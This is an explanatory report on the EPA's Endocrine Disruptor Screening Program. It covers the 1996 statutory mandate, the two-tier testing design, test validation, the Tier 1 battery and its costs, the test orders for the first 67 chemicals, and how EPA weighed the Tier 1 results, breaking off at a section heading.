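# The EPA Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program and the throughput of tiered testing

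## What the program must do and how its two tiers work

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP) to find out which pesticides and other chemicals interfere with hormones. In August 1996, Congress ordered EPA to create the program, and in 1998 EPA designed it in two stages. Tier 1 is a set of screening tests, and Tier 2 is a set of longer animal studies for the chemicals that look suspect in Tier 1. According to EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024), the agency began sending out test orders, which legally require a company to run specified tests and submit the results, on October 29, 2009. By 2015 it had Tier 1 results for 52 chemicals and had recommended 18 of them for Tier 2. The EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, found in *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program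 Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021) that EPA had not issued any Tier 2 test orders. On its program page, *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP)*, last updated in August 2026, EPA still lists its current work under the heading of rebuilding the program.

### Hormones and endocrine disruption

Hormones are substances that glands such as the ovaries, testes and thyroid release into the blood to act on organs elsewhere in the body. Many of them bind to a receptor inside a cell, and the two together switch a biological process on or off. In its detailed plan for the program, *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program; Proposed Statement of Policy* (1998), EPA counted more than 50 hormones in humans and other vertebrates.

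The program covers three hormone systems. Estrogens, such as estradiol, and androgens, such as testosterone, govern the growth and function of the reproductive organs. Thyroid hormone governs growth and how the body produces energy.

An endocrine disruptor is a chemical that mimics, blocks or otherwise interferes with a hormone. A chemical shaped enough like estradiol can bind to the estrogen receptor and trigger the same response. Another may bind without triggering a response and keep the real hormone out. Some chemicals slow the enzymes that make the hormone, without binding to a receptor.

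Some chemicals can cause harm at very low concentrations. Tributyltin gave female dog whelks, a kind of sea snail, male features at parts per trillion. When EPA planned the program, researchers had reported harm in people with relatively high exposure to certain contaminants, but the agency considered it unclear whether the levels in ordinary food, water and surroundings affected the general population. A small disturbance during development, pregnancy or nursing can have lasting effects, some of which appear only when the animal reaches reproductive age. Studies that look for such harm are slow because they have to follow animals from one generation into the next.

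### What Congress required

The *Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* became law on August 3, 1996. It amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, whose section 408(p) now sets out what EPA must do about hormone-like effects. *Attachment A*, on omb.report, reproduces the section's seven paragraphs in full.

| Paragraph | What EPA must or may do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Develop a screening program from "appropriate validated test systems" and other scientifically relevant information | August 3, 1998 |
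| 2 | Implement the program, after public comment and review by an outside scientific panel | August 3, 1999 |
| 3 | Provide for the testing of all pesticide chemicals; it may add certain other substances | None |
| 4 | It may exempt a substance that it expects to have no estrogen-like effect in humans | None |
| 5 | Order companies to run the tests and submit the results | A reasonable period, which EPA sets for each order |
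| 6 | Take appropriate action on any substance that proves to have an endocrine effect on humans | None |
| 7 | Report findings and recommendations to Congress | August 3, 2000 |

The requirement to use validated tests turned out to be demanding. A test is valid if it measures the biological effect of interest and gives consistent results in different laboratories. EPA still had to establish this for the tests it wanted to use.

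All three calendar deadlines concern the program as a whole. Congress set no date by which EPA had to test any particular chemical, or all of them, so the agency and its auditor could reach different verdicts and both be right. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023) maintains that the agency met the 1999 and 2000 deadlines, on the grounds that implementation began with its 1998 notice and the statute names neither the steps of implementation nor its end. The EPA Office of Inspector General relied on the third paragraph and concluded that EPA had not carried out the duty to test all pesticide chemicals. EPA did send Congress a report in August 2000, but it could hardly have contained screening findings, since the first test orders were nine years away. EPA's schedule of December 1998 had put those orders in December 2001.

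The category "all pesticide chemicals" includes both the active ingredients that kill pests and the inert ingredients, which are the other substances in the product. EPA can exempt chemicals, as it did in 2023 with citric acid, which has no endocrine activity and no toxic effects at the levels people consume.

The fifth paragraph contains the only direct threat to sales. If a registrant, the company that holds a pesticide's registration, fails to comply with a test order, EPA must issue a notice that it intends to suspend sale of the substance. The suspension becomes final after 30 days unless the company complies or someone harmed by the notice asks for a hearing. The hearing can consider only whether the company obeyed the order, not whether the chemical is dangerous. EPA therefore cannot use this paragraph to suspend a company's sales if the company has received no order.

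The sixth paragraph requires EPA to protect the public but gives it no new power to do so. The agency has to use other laws, chiefly the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, under which it registers pesticides and can restrict their use.

### What EPA added in 1998

Section 408(p) requires EPA to test only pesticide chemicals, and only for estrogen-like effects in humans. It also allows the agency to designate other endocrine effects, and to test other substances that add to a pesticide's effect if a substantial population may be exposed to them. An amendment to the Safe Drinking Water Act in the same year let EPA test substances in sources of drinking water under a similar condition.

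In October 1996, EPA formed the Endocrine Disruptor Screening and Testing Advisory Committee to advise it on the program's scope. Its members came from the chemical and pesticide industries, federal and state agencies, labor, environmental and public health groups, and universities. The committee had to recommend how to choose chemicals, which tests to use and validate, when a screening result should lead to further testing, and how to inform the public. It delivered its final report in August 1998, with recommendations that all its members supported.

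On its advice, EPA widened the program beyond estrogen to the androgen and thyroid systems, beyond humans to fish and wildlife, and beyond pesticides to commercial chemicals, cosmetic ingredients, food additives and nutritional supplements. The agency announced the outline in *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* (1998), which two assistant administrators signed on July 31, three days before the first statutory deadline.

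EPA had sensible reasons for each addition. The three hormone systems were among the best studied, laboratory tests for them already existed, and together they covered reproduction, development and growth. Harm to wildlife can also give early warning of harm to people. But the additions gave EPA more kinds of test to validate, more species to test on and far more chemicals to screen, while Congress's deadlines stayed the same. In its 2023 strategy, EPA called its statutory duties "obligations" and its own additions "commitments", and said that limited resources required it to address human effects first.

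### Why there are two tiers

Section 408(p) does not mention tiers. The committee recommended the two-stage design because EPA had thousands of chemicals to consider and too few laboratories to put all of them through long animal studies. A cheaper set of tests would remove the chemicals with no potential to affect the hormone systems, and only the rest would need Tier 2.

EPA planned to sort chemicals by their existing data before testing any of them. It would set aside those that the data showed were unlikely to affect the three systems. EPA expected most chemicals to have too little data, and these would go into a queue for Tier 1. A chemical with data equivalent to Tier 1 results could go directly to Tier 2, and a company could also choose to skip Tier 1 and start with the Tier 2 studies. EPA expected fewer than 100 chemicals to have enough data to bypass both tiers.

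Tier 1 shows whether a chemical has the potential to interact with the estrogen, androgen or thyroid system. It now consists of 11 assays, or laboratory tests, some on cells or tissue and some on live animals. Tier 2 shows whether the interaction causes harm, what the harm is, and how it varies with the dose. Regulators need the dose data to set an exposure limit.

Tier 2 tests take much more effort than Tier 1 tests. In one three-day Tier 1 test in the 1998 plan, technicians would dose female rats whose ovaries had been removed and then weigh the uterus, which grows in response to an estrogen. The Tier 2 rat study covers two generations, from the mating of the first to the young of the second. It needs at least three dose levels and an untreated control group, each with at least 20 males and enough females to produce 20 pregnancies. The Tier 2 fish study in the 1998 plan could last 300 days.

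EPA wanted Tier 1 to miss as few active chemicals as possible, so it accepted some false alarms. A chemical may bind to a receptor in a dish but have no effect in an animal because the gut does not absorb it or the body quickly breaks it down. Some Tier 1 tests also use injection, which makes an effect easier to detect because the chemical avoids first-pass metabolism in the liver. Tier 2 studies use a realistic route of exposure.

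If a chemical is negative in every Tier 1 test, EPA can stop testing it. A positive Tier 1 result shows only that the chemical warrants a closer look, and a negative Tier 2 result overrides it. EPA therefore concluded in 1998 that a positive Tier 1 result was not enough for the determination Congress had asked for, and that only completed Tier 2 tests could show that a substance was an endocrine disruptor. On that reading, a stalled second tier delays information about dose and also leaves the chemicals that looked most suspect in screening without the finding on which the duty to act in the sixth paragraph depends.

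### How many chemicals, who pays and who reviews

In 1998 EPA was considering about 87,000 substances as candidates for screening. Its later list of chemicals within the program's scope has about 10,000, of which 1,315 were pesticides, according to what senior staff told the EPA Office of Inspector General in December 2020. List 1, the first batch for Tier 1, had 67 chemicals, but companies cancelled or discontinued 15 of them, leaving 52. Even if all 52 were among the 1,315 pesticides, they would make up about 4 percent of that total.

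Companies pay for the tests that EPA orders. If several companies made or imported the same chemical, EPA planned to send each one an order and a list of the other recipients, so that they could run one set of tests and split the cost. Companies that could not agree would have to accept binding arbitration.

EPA reviews the results, and its Office of Pesticide Programs oversees the work. Reviewers weigh the endocrine data with other information on a chemical's hazards, estimate how much of it people or wildlife encounter, and combine the two into a risk assessment, on which EPA bases any restriction. Industry pays for most of the testing, but EPA still needs public money and staff to write the orders, answer companies' objections and read the studies. A shortage of either can delay a chemical's evaluation, as can a shortage of laboratories.

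### Throughput, backlog and the default outcome

To see where a tiered program slows down, suppose a city wants to know which of its 100 elevators are unsafe. An inspector gives 20 elevators a year a quick visual check. One in four looks suspect and goes to an engineer for a full load test, but the engineer can test only 2 a year.

Throughput is the number of cases a stage completes per year, here 20 for the visual check and 2 for the load test. Escalation sends a case from the screening stage to the confirmatory stage. A stage's backlog is the set of cases that are due for it but have not completed it. After five years, the inspector has checked all 100 elevators and escalated 25, and the engineer has tested 10 of those. The load test therefore has a backlog of 15, which someone looking only at the completed visual checks would miss.

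The default outcome is what happens to the 15 in the meantime. If the city lets them run, the passengers bear the risk of the delay. Locking them puts the cost on the owners, which gives the owners a reason to press for a second engineer.

A registered pesticide stays on sale by default. No one may sell an unregistered pesticide in the United States, and EPA must re-examine each registration every 15 years, but an unfinished endocrine assessment does not end a registration. EPA wrote in 1998 that it did not intend to delay re-registrations or renewals until the screening program was running.

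A pesticide that stays on sale in this way has still gone through other safety reviews, some of which detect hormonal harm. The EPA Office of Inspector General noted that between August 1999 and September 2009, before any company had received an EDSP test order, EPA reviewed 1,095 pesticides under the pesticide law and regulated 79 of them because of endocrine effects. EPA has also argued that a limit strict enough to prevent a pesticide's most sensitive effect will prevent any endocrine effect that appears only at higher doses. That argument holds only where EPA has adequate endocrine data to compare, and in 2023 EPA was still trying to establish whether it had such data for many older pesticides.

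## Validating the tests and issuing the first orders

Thirteen years passed between the August 1996 law and the first test order on October 29, 2009. The advisory committee spent the first two years designing the program. Most of the remaining time went into validation because, according to EPA's *Technical Review Document for Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP)* (2008), none of the Tier 1 tests the committee recommended had been validated by 1998. Section 408(p) required validated tests, and a 2000 act placed a similar duty on all federal agencies for any new or revised test method.

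EPA also had to choose the first chemicals to screen and write the procedures for issuing and answering orders. It proposed a selection method in December 2002 and finalized it in September 2005. It published a draft list of chemicals in June 2007 and draft procedures in December 2007, and completed both in April 2009.

The work ran well over schedule in its last two years. In 2007, Henry Waxman, chair of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, asked EPA how it could speed up. EPA's *Responses to Questions from the House of Representatives* (2007) gave mid-2008 as the date for the first orders, which the agency missed by more than a year. A review of the procedures by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) took up part of that time. The drafts in EPA's *Submission to OMB under EO 12866* (2009) are dated August 11, 2008, at the start of the review, and March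 26, 2009, at its end.

### How EPA validated a test

EPA took each test through five stages. In the first, test development, staff reviewed the scientific literature on the candidate methods, considered their cost, and wrote an initial protocol, the instructions for running the test. In the second, prevalidation, laboratories refined and standardized the protocol, and a second laboratory usually tried to run the test from it.

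Several independent laboratories then ran the finished protocol on the same chemicals so EPA could measure how much the results varied between laboratories. EPA expected some of the chemicals to interact with a hormone system and others not to. Its validation principles called for coded samples so that the laboratories would not know which was which.

The fourth stage was peer review. For six of the 11 tests in the final battery, EPA hired a contractor to run the review. The contractor chose five outside experts for each test, and EPA's only contact with them was a conference call at the start. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that publishes international test methods, arranged the reviews of the other five tests, which it had helped to validate. In the fifth stage, regulatory acceptance, EPA adopted the tests for official use.

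EPA set up its first advisory body on validation, the Endocrine Disruptor Methods Validation Subcommittee, in October 2001. That was almost three years after it had published its detailed plan, and two months before the first test orders were due under that plan. A full committee, the Endocrine Disruptor Methods Validation Advisory Committee, replaced the subcommittee in June 2004. Both bodies advised on protocols, the design of the validation studies and how to interpret the data. After 2006 the role passed to the Scientific Advisory Panel, a standing group of outside scientists that reviews EPA's pesticide work.

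Seven of the ten tests that the 1998 committee recommended reached the final battery. EPA dropped a second androgen receptor test, chose a different fish test, and replaced a hormone-production test on minced rat testes with one on human cells. It also added two tests that the committee had named as alternatives. The human-cell test was one of two that had not finished peer review by March 2008.

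On some questions EPA accepted a known weakness to avoid more delay. Some strains of laboratory rat may respond less than others to a hormone-like chemical. After an advisory committee reviewed the evidence in 2003, EPA concluded that it could not identify a most sensitive strain without considerable research, which would substantially delay the start of testing. It kept the Sprague-Dawley rat, which laboratories already used widely, and allowed one alternative strain. EPA also looked for a Tier 1 test that would expose rats before birth, when hormones guide development. The scientists it consulted agreed that such a test was desirable, but none could propose one that worked, so testing for the effects of prenatal exposure in mammals remained in Tier 2.

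### The Tier 1 battery

EPA published the final battery in October 2009 in *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Announcing the Availability of the Tier 1 Screening Battery*. Five of the tests are in vitro, run on cells or material taken from tissue, and the other six are in vivo, run on live animals. In the table below, the hormone systems come from EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Tier 1 Battery of Assays*, and the animal numbers come from Bishop and Willett's *The Use and Acceptance of Other Scientifically Relevant Information (OSRI)* (2014).

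| Test | Type | What it measures | Hormone system | Animals per chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estrogen receptor binding | In vitro | How strongly the chemical binds to estrogen receptors from rat uterus | Estrogen | 13 |
| Estrogen receptor transcriptional activation | In vitro | Whether binding switches on a gene in human cells | Estrogen | 0 |
| Androgen receptor binding | In vitro | How strongly the chemical binds to androgen receptors from rat prostate | Androgen | 10 |
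| Steroidogenesis | In vitro | Output of estradiol and testosterone by human adrenal tumor cells | Estrogen, androgen | 0 |
| Aromatase | In vitro | Whether the chemical inhibits the enzyme that turns androgens into estrogens | Estrogen | 0 |
| Uterotrophic | In vivo | Weight of the uterus in rats without ovaries | Estrogen | 18 |
| Hershberger | In vivo | Weight of five androgen-dependent tissues in castrated young rats | Androgen | 48 |
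| Pubertal male | In vivo | Age at puberty, growth of reproductive organs, thyroid hormone and thyroid gland in rats | Androgen, thyroid | 45 |
| Pubertal female | In vivo | Age at puberty, weight of the uterus, thyroid hormone and thyroid gland in rats | Estrogen, thyroid | 45 |
| Fish short-term reproduction | In vivo | Egg production, sex characteristics and an egg-yolk protein in fathead minnows | Estrogen, androgen | 96 |
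| Amphibian metamorphosis | In vivo | Hindlimb growth and thyroid gland in tadpoles | Thyroid | 320 |

The tests overlap because each misses things that another can detect. A binding test is quick and simple, but it cannot show whether a chemical activates the receptor or blocks it. The transcriptional activation test can detect activation because its cells contain a gene that an activated estrogen receptor switches on. Neither test shows much about what a living body does to the chemical. Technicians preferably inject the chemical in the uterotrophic test, to bypass the liver, but give it by mouth in the pubertal female test. If a chemical is active only when given by mouth, the body may have to convert it before it can act on a hormone system.

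Combined results can also lead reviewers to a conclusion that no single test in the battery would support. If a chemical delays puberty in both male and female rats but none of the in vitro tests is positive, it probably impairs the hypothalamus and the pituitary gland, which control the ovaries and testes from the brain.

Only three of the tests detect thyroid effects, and all three use live animals. EPA expects three tests in the battery to detect chemicals that block the estrogen receptor, but the validation studies included no such chemical, so nobody had confirmed that they could when EPA issued the first orders.

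The Scientific Advisory Panel reviewed the proposed battery in March 2008 and found it adequate to begin screening. The panel rejected a suggestion from public commenters to replace the two pubertal tests with a 15-day test on adult male rats, because the pubertal tests cover both sexes and can detect effects on development. It also asked EPA to keep refining the battery as the science advanced. EPA adopted the battery as proposed. The animal-rights group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which had sent the panel a list of scientific flaws in the tests, complains in its timeline of the program that EPA did so despite criticism from several stakeholders and from the panel itself. Both accounts can be true, since the panel approved the battery only as a starting point.

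### What the battery costs

EPA's *Research Supporting the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* puts the cost of the agency's current tests at about $1 million per chemical and their capacity at 50 to 100 chemicals a year. *Ambitious Plan to Screen for Endocrine Disruptors Unveiled*, by the journalist Paul Smaglik, reported a much lower early estimate of $200,000 per chemical for the first tier, but that plan relied on high-throughput screening against five hormone receptors, a much smaller task than the final battery. At $1 million each, a full battery on all 52 chemicals that stayed on List 1 would have cost companies about $52 million, before any savings from existing studies.

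In 2007 EPA estimated that the in vitro tests would take 6 months, the fish and amphibian tests 12 months, and the pubertal tests 15 months, including time to find a laboratory, prepare the animals and write the report. If laboratories ran all the tests at the same time, a chemical could complete Tier 1 in about 15 months, which EPA called a very ambitious schedule. The pubertal tests, which the agency had kept in the battery, therefore determined the minimum time. EPA had no estimate of how many chemicals laboratories could handle at once, and expected the market to add capacity after the orders went out.

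A full battery uses 595 animals per chemical, more than half of them tadpoles. Bishop and Willett estimated that the 52 chemicals required 27,731 animals, after allowing for the tests EPA waived. Bishop worked for PETA and Willett for the Humane Society of the United States, both of which oppose much animal testing, but their estimate is probably too low because it counts only the animals in the tests themselves. A pubertal test, for example, uses 45 young rats, but a laboratory has to breed about 200 to get them because no two rats in the same dose group may come from the same litter. The laboratory usually discards the other 155 and the 15 to 20 mothers. The estimate also leaves out the animals used in preliminary studies to find the highest tolerable dose.

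### Validating the Tier 2 tests

EPA gave priority to Tier 1, and validation of Tier 2 fell behind. The agency planned five Tier 2 tests, on rats, birds, amphibians, fish and mysids (small shrimp-like animals). By 2007 only the two-generation rat study had completed peer review. EPA expected to finish the other four by 2010. In October 2009, a week before the first Tier 1 order, it revised the date to 2011. The Scientific Advisory Panel did not review the proposed wildlife tests until June 2013, by which time companies had submitted most of their Tier 1 data.

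None of the five tests on the 2007 list was designed specifically to study the thyroid in mammals, although three of the Tier 1 tests could flag a chemical for thyroid effects. *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program*, a presentation by two EPA officials (Cowles and Dix, 2015), reports that EPA's 2015 Tier 2 recommendations included a comparative thyroid assay for human health, which was not on that list. The fish test had also changed, from a two-generation study to an extended one-generation study in medaka, a small fish.

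EPA lacked validated tests for wildlife, but the rat study, which it used to assess effects on people, was ready. EPA told Waxman that it could order one as soon as it had reviewed a chemical's Tier 1 results, provided that OMB had approved the request for data. For many pesticides, however, this Tier 2 test added the least new information. EPA noted that active ingredients used on food, such as the herbicide atrazine, already had two-generation rat data, because companies need them for registration. Most of those studies predated the 1998 protocol, the first to include several hormone-related measurements that EPA needed. Bishop and Willett found that companies could cite a study under that protocol for only three of 47 chemicals.

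### Whether to wait for the whole battery

By 2007, peer reviewers had finished reviewing two of the Tier 1 tests, the uterotrophic and the Hershberger. EPA could have ordered those two immediately and added the others as they passed, but it chose to wait until every candidate had been reviewed before deciding which tests the battery would include. It planned to use each Tier 2 test as soon as it was validated, because it did not intend to run the Tier 2 tests as a set.

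EPA had a reasonable case for waiting. It had designed the battery to work as a whole, and a negative uterotrophic result does not rule out effects on androgens, the thyroid or hormone production. Companies that received orders in installments would have had to arrange testing several times for the same chemical. EPA also wanted to use the first batch to evaluate the complete battery before making it routine, and it acknowledged that this would delay the second round of orders.

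The case for starting early is that the uterotrophic test screens for estrogen-like effects, the only kind Congress had required EPA to look for. Even partial results would have given EPA some information about chemicals people were already exposed to and about how quickly laboratories could work.

Because EPA waited for the complete battery, it could not start until the slowest test was validated. That test was estrogen receptor binding, which EPA describes as rapid and technically simple. During the OMB review, EPA reported that validation was complete for every other test in the proposed battery and that it expected to finish this one in March 2009. However, EPA also needed the procedures and the list of chemicals before it could issue orders for any test. The procedures came out of the same review that March, and the list followed in April. Starting early with two tests would have saved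 time only if EPA had also finished the procedures and the list sooner.

Interest groups wanted different things from the program. Two months after the first orders, the Environmental Defense Fund (2009), an environmental group, reported that many chemical manufacturers considered the new tests superfluous because regulators already required conventional tests. The group noted that more than 12 years had passed since the law and asked whether EPA would now get the data. Animal-welfare groups shared the manufacturers' interest in existing data. PETA sent EPA existing studies on most of the chemicals on the 2007 draft list and warned that companies might repeat each other's tests. In 2000, a federal advisory committee on alternatives to animal testing had recommended that EPA robustly validate every proposed method, including the traditional animal tests. More validation would delay the results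 that environmental groups wanted early. Greater use of existing data could have reduced both the number of animals used and the time needed, if EPA was willing to accept the data.

### Choosing the first 67 chemicals

EPA chose chemicals for List 1 based on how people and wildlife are exposed to them, not on suspicion that they disrupt hormones. EPA's *First List of Chemicals for Tier 1 Screening* lists four routes of exposure for active ingredients: food, drinking water, use around the home, and work. An active ingredient qualified if it appeared in all four, or in three that included food and work. For high-volume inert ingredients, EPA checked for the chemical in human tissue or fluids, wildlife, drinking water, and indoor air. An inert ingredient qualified if it appeared in all four, or in three that included the human samples.

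The draft list of June 2007 had 73 chemicals. EPA removed four because changes in their use had eliminated a route of exposure. It removed two others, azinphos-methyl and fenvalerate, because it expected all their uses to end before companies could produce Tier 2 data in 2012. The final list had 58 active and 9 inert ingredients.

Ranking chemicals by exposure was simple to administer, and EPA wanted its first results quickly enough to evaluate the battery. For the same reason, it declined public nominations for List 1. Ranking by exposure also prioritizes the chemicals that could affect the most people if they turned out to be harmful. But it ignores evidence of hazard, so a little-used chemical with strong signs of hormonal activity would have to wait. EPA also cannot use the List 1 results to estimate what share of all pesticides would test positive, because the chemicals were not a random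 sample.

### The orders and who received them

Before sending the orders, EPA needed OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how much information federal agencies may demand. OMB's *Notice of Office of Management and Budget Action* approved the request for the 67 chemicals only and estimated that it would take 161,415 hours of work. According to Bishop and Willett, OMB also told EPA to accept existing studies in place of new tests "to the greatest extent possible". EPA had to report on how it had handled those studies before ordering tests on more chemicals.

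EPA announced in the Federal Register (2009) that it would issue the orders between October 29, 2009, and February 26, 2010, and that companies would have two years from the date of each order to submit their data. Cowles and Dix put the total at 762 orders for the 67 chemicals. Of these, 237 went to pesticide companies and 525 to companies that made or imported inert ingredients, an average of about 4 orders for each active ingredient and 58 for each inert ingredient.

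Each company had about three months to give its first response. It could agree to run the tests, join a consortium with other recipients, cite existing studies, cancel its registration, stop selling the chemical for use in pesticides, or argue that the order did not apply to it. A company that bought its active ingredient from another registered maker could claim a formulator's exemption. The herbicide 2,4-D is a typical case in EPA's *Status of EDSP Orders/DCIs as of July 24, 2015* (2015). Ten companies received orders for it on October 29, 2009. Nine formed a consortium that submitted one set of data, and the tenth received an exemption. For the insecticide malathion, EPA sent seven orders on a single day in November 2009. One company produced the data, and the other six received exemptions.

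Companies formed consortia for 30 of the active ingredients and two of the inerts. Another 22 active ingredients had a single manufacturer. Fifteen chemicals dropped out. Companies cancelled the registrations of six pesticides at the outset and of two more, dicofol and endosulfan, after they had already sent EPA existing studies. Seven of the nine inerts also left the list, mostly because manufacturers chose not to sell them for use in pesticides. Those seven inerts were five phthalates, which are best known as plastic softeners, and the solvents toluene and methyl ethyl ketone.

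More than two-thirds of the orders therefore concerned inerts, but these orders led to new data on only two, acetone and isophorone. They caused the other seven to leave the pesticide market without going through Tier 1, though companies could still sell them for other purposes. Counting these seven as completed cases would overstate how much EPA learned about their effects on hormones.

The withdrawals also help to explain why counts of the Tier 1 test orders differ. The figure of 762 includes every letter to every company, but the EPA Office of Inspector General counted 52 orders in its 2021 report, most likely one for each chemical that remained after the 15 dropped out. The lower figure is more useful for measuring throughput, because a consortium of nine companies still produces only one set of results.

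### Existing studies in place of new tests

Companies could save money by citing studies they already owned instead of running new tests. A survey by CropLife America, a pesticide trade association, put the total cost of preparing these submissions at about $1.6 million for all of List 1, compared with $1 million per chemical for new tests. Bishop and Willett examined the submissions on 47 chemicals. A full battery on all 47 would have meant 517 tests, and companies asked EPA to waive 412 of them. EPA granted 93 of those waivers, or 23 percent, and granted none for 20 of the chemicals. Atrazine, which scientists had studied extensively, was the exception, with 10 waivers out of 11.

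EPA often accepted a study in place of a Tier 1 test if the study used the same method or had a positive result. It rarely accepted studies that companies had done to register their pesticides, and never in place of an in vitro test. It accepted mammalian studies in place of the tadpole test for two chemicals, carbaryl and metribuzin, whose studies both pointed to a thyroid effect, but it did not accept negative mammalian studies for this purpose.

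Treating positive and negative results differently makes sense in a screen meant to miss as few active chemicals as possible. One positive study is enough to show that a chemical might interact with a hormone system, but a negative study may only mean that the researchers did not measure the right thing. That was more likely with the registration studies because nearly all of them predated the 1998 protocols. Even so, 23 percent is hard to reconcile with OMB's instruction.

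Bishop and Willett's more telling criticism is that EPA's guidance came too late. EPA published general guidance on existing studies in March 2009 but did not explain how much weight each kind of study would carry. It issued draft guidance on weighing the evidence in November 2010 and the final version in September 2011. By then companies had long since submitted their existing studies, and most were close to the deadline for their new data. They had to guess what EPA would accept, and they guessed so differently that their reports ranged from 7 pages to more than 200.

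### Extended deadlines

The review of existing studies also took up part of the two years that companies had for testing. Cowles and Dix date that review from January to December 2010. If a company learned in December 2010 that EPA had refused to waive the pubertal tests, and its order was due in November 2011, it had 11 months left for work that EPA had estimated would take 15.

EPA granted many extensions, usually for one to four tests on a chemical. Atrazine's one remaining test was due in February 2012, three months after the original deadline. The makers of the insecticides permethrin and cypermethrin had until November 30, 2012, to finish their last tests, and the makers of tetrachlorvinphos had until February 25, 2013, almost 16 months after the original deadline. Refused waivers don't explain all of the delay, because the maker of fenbutatin oxide, which kills mites, agreed at the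 start to run every test and still received eight extra months for one. In 2007 EPA had predicted that shortages of laboratory capacity and inexperience with the new tests would slow the first batch.

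## Interpreting the Tier 1 results

Companies submitted Tier 1 data on 50 active and two inert ingredients. For each chemical, EPA used the results of up to 11 tests and any existing studies to decide whether to recommend Tier 2 testing. Its weight-of-evidence method was a structured judgment of all the data rather than a calculation with a passing score.

In May 2011, the EPA Office of Inspector General recommended that EPA finalize its criteria for interpreting Tier 1 results before the data arrived, because choosing them afterward could give an appearance of bias. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program; Weight-of-Evidence Guidance Document; Notice of Availability* (2011) announced the final guidance on September 28, one month before the first companies' data were due.

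### The steps in the 2011 guidance

Reviewers start with a hypothesis, for example that a chemical blocks the androgen receptor, and look for evidence for and against it. EPA's *EDSP Tier 1 screening assays* (2023) lists eight such mechanisms across the three hormone systems. A chemical can activate or block the estrogen receptor, activate or block the androgen receptor, or change the production of estrogens or androgens. It can also disturb the chain of glands that controls the reproductive organs, or the one that controls the thyroid.

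Reviewers first check the quality of each study and its relevance to the hypothesis. Each test has performance criteria that a laboratory's results should meet. If the results fall outside those limits, reviewers have to decide whether the study is still usable.

Reviewers then look for overt toxicity, meaning signs that the dose made the animals generally ill. A rat that loses a lot of weight may reach puberty late even if the chemical has no direct effect on its hormones. According to Cowles and Dix, EPA's signs of overt toxicity included death, tremors, loss of coordination, abnormal swimming in fish and tadpoles, and a drop of 10 percent or more in the body weight of mammals. Sometimes one sign was enough for reviewers to dismiss a result, but in the fish test they generally wanted to see other responses as well as weight loss.

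The Scientific Advisory Panel, which reviewed the method in July 2013, agreed that effects on hormones at overtly toxic doses deserve little or no weight. This rule prevents false alarms, but it also makes the screen less cautious, because reviewers may set aside the effect of a chemical that disrupts hormones only at doses close to toxic ones.

The third step is to see whether the tests agree. Reviewers look for redundancy, where several tests detect the same mechanism, and complementarity, where tests detect different steps in one chain of events. Suppose a chemical binds to the estrogen receptor, switches on the gene in the transcriptional activation test and increases the weight of the rat uterus. The first two results support each other at the level of the receptor, and the third shows that the effect also occurs in a living animal. A positive result that no other test supports counts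 for less.

This standard is harder to meet for the thyroid, because the battery has only three thyroid tests and none of them uses cells. EPA gave the panel case studies of four unnamed chemicals from List 1 and, for all four, asked about thyroid findings that lacked complementary and redundant responses.

Some conflicts between tests have no obvious resolution. In 1998 the advisory committee appended example decision tables to its recommendations. The appendix, available online as EPA (2015), mentions a "hold box" for chemicals with positive in vitro and negative in vivo results, but gives no example of how to handle such a chemical. The animal-welfare groups' comments, PETA (2013), describe EPA's method as reasonably straightforward and transparent, but object that EPA had not made clear what it would do in the opposite case, when the tests for a mechanism were negative and the animal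 tests were positive.

Next, reviewers add other scientifically relevant information, such as the studies companies had already done to register a pesticide. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, which advises chemical companies, concluded in *EPA Issues Final EDSP Weight of Evidence Guidance* that EPA would treat these data as a secondary resource at best. But the fifth case study EPA showed the panel, on a chemical outside List 1, relied on existing data and used no Tier 1 tests. The panel found this case particularly intriguing, and some members suggested that good existing data could help EPA decide which Tier 1 tests a chemical needed, though by then companies had already run the tests on List 1 chemicals.

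Finally, reviewers decide whether the chemical needs Tier 2 testing and, if so, whether it needs a full study or one aimed at a particular effect. The guidance assigns no fixed weight to any test. Chemical Processing's *EPA Issues Final Weight-of-Evidence Guidance* (2011) describes how reviewers tabulate the results by type of study and effect, then decide based on all the evidence together.

Such a method can handle unusual cases that a formula would get wrong, but outsiders have trouble checking it. The FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel's *A Set of Scientific Issues Being Considered by the Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) identifies this weakness. The panel's 17 members, 11 from universities and six from government bodies, found the process sound and the individual studies well described, but said EPA had not always explained in enough detail how it reached its preliminary conclusions.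 Some members thought EPA could eventually rank the measurements by how much they reveal about each of the eight mechanisms.

### An example of conflicting results

Cowles and Dix showed how reviewers laid out the estrogen evidence for an unnamed chemical, X1.

| Tier 1 test | Result for Chemical X1 |
|---|---|
| Estrogen receptor binding | Equivocal |
| Estrogen receptor transcriptional activation | Negative |
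| Aromatase | Negative |
| Steroidogenesis | Positive |
| Uterotrophic | Negative |
| Pubertal female | Negative on all estrogen-related measurements |
| Fish short-term reproduction | Egg production down 44 percent at the middle concentration and fertility down 1.3 percent at the highest; most other measurements negative |

The first two results give little reason to think that X1 activates the estrogen receptor, and the negative uterotrophic test is consistent with them. The positive steroidogenesis test suggests that X1 instead changes the amount of hormone that cells produce. If that change also occurred in living animals, it could have affected puberty in the female rats, but they developed normally.

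The fish result is harder to interpret. A change in hormone production could explain a 44 percent fall in egg production, but so could other kinds of stress, and most of the other fish measurements did not support a hormonal cause. Reviewers therefore had to decide whether one positive result in cells and one in fish formed a pattern. Cowles and Dix did not give EPA's conclusion on X1.

### Who reviewed the data and how long it took

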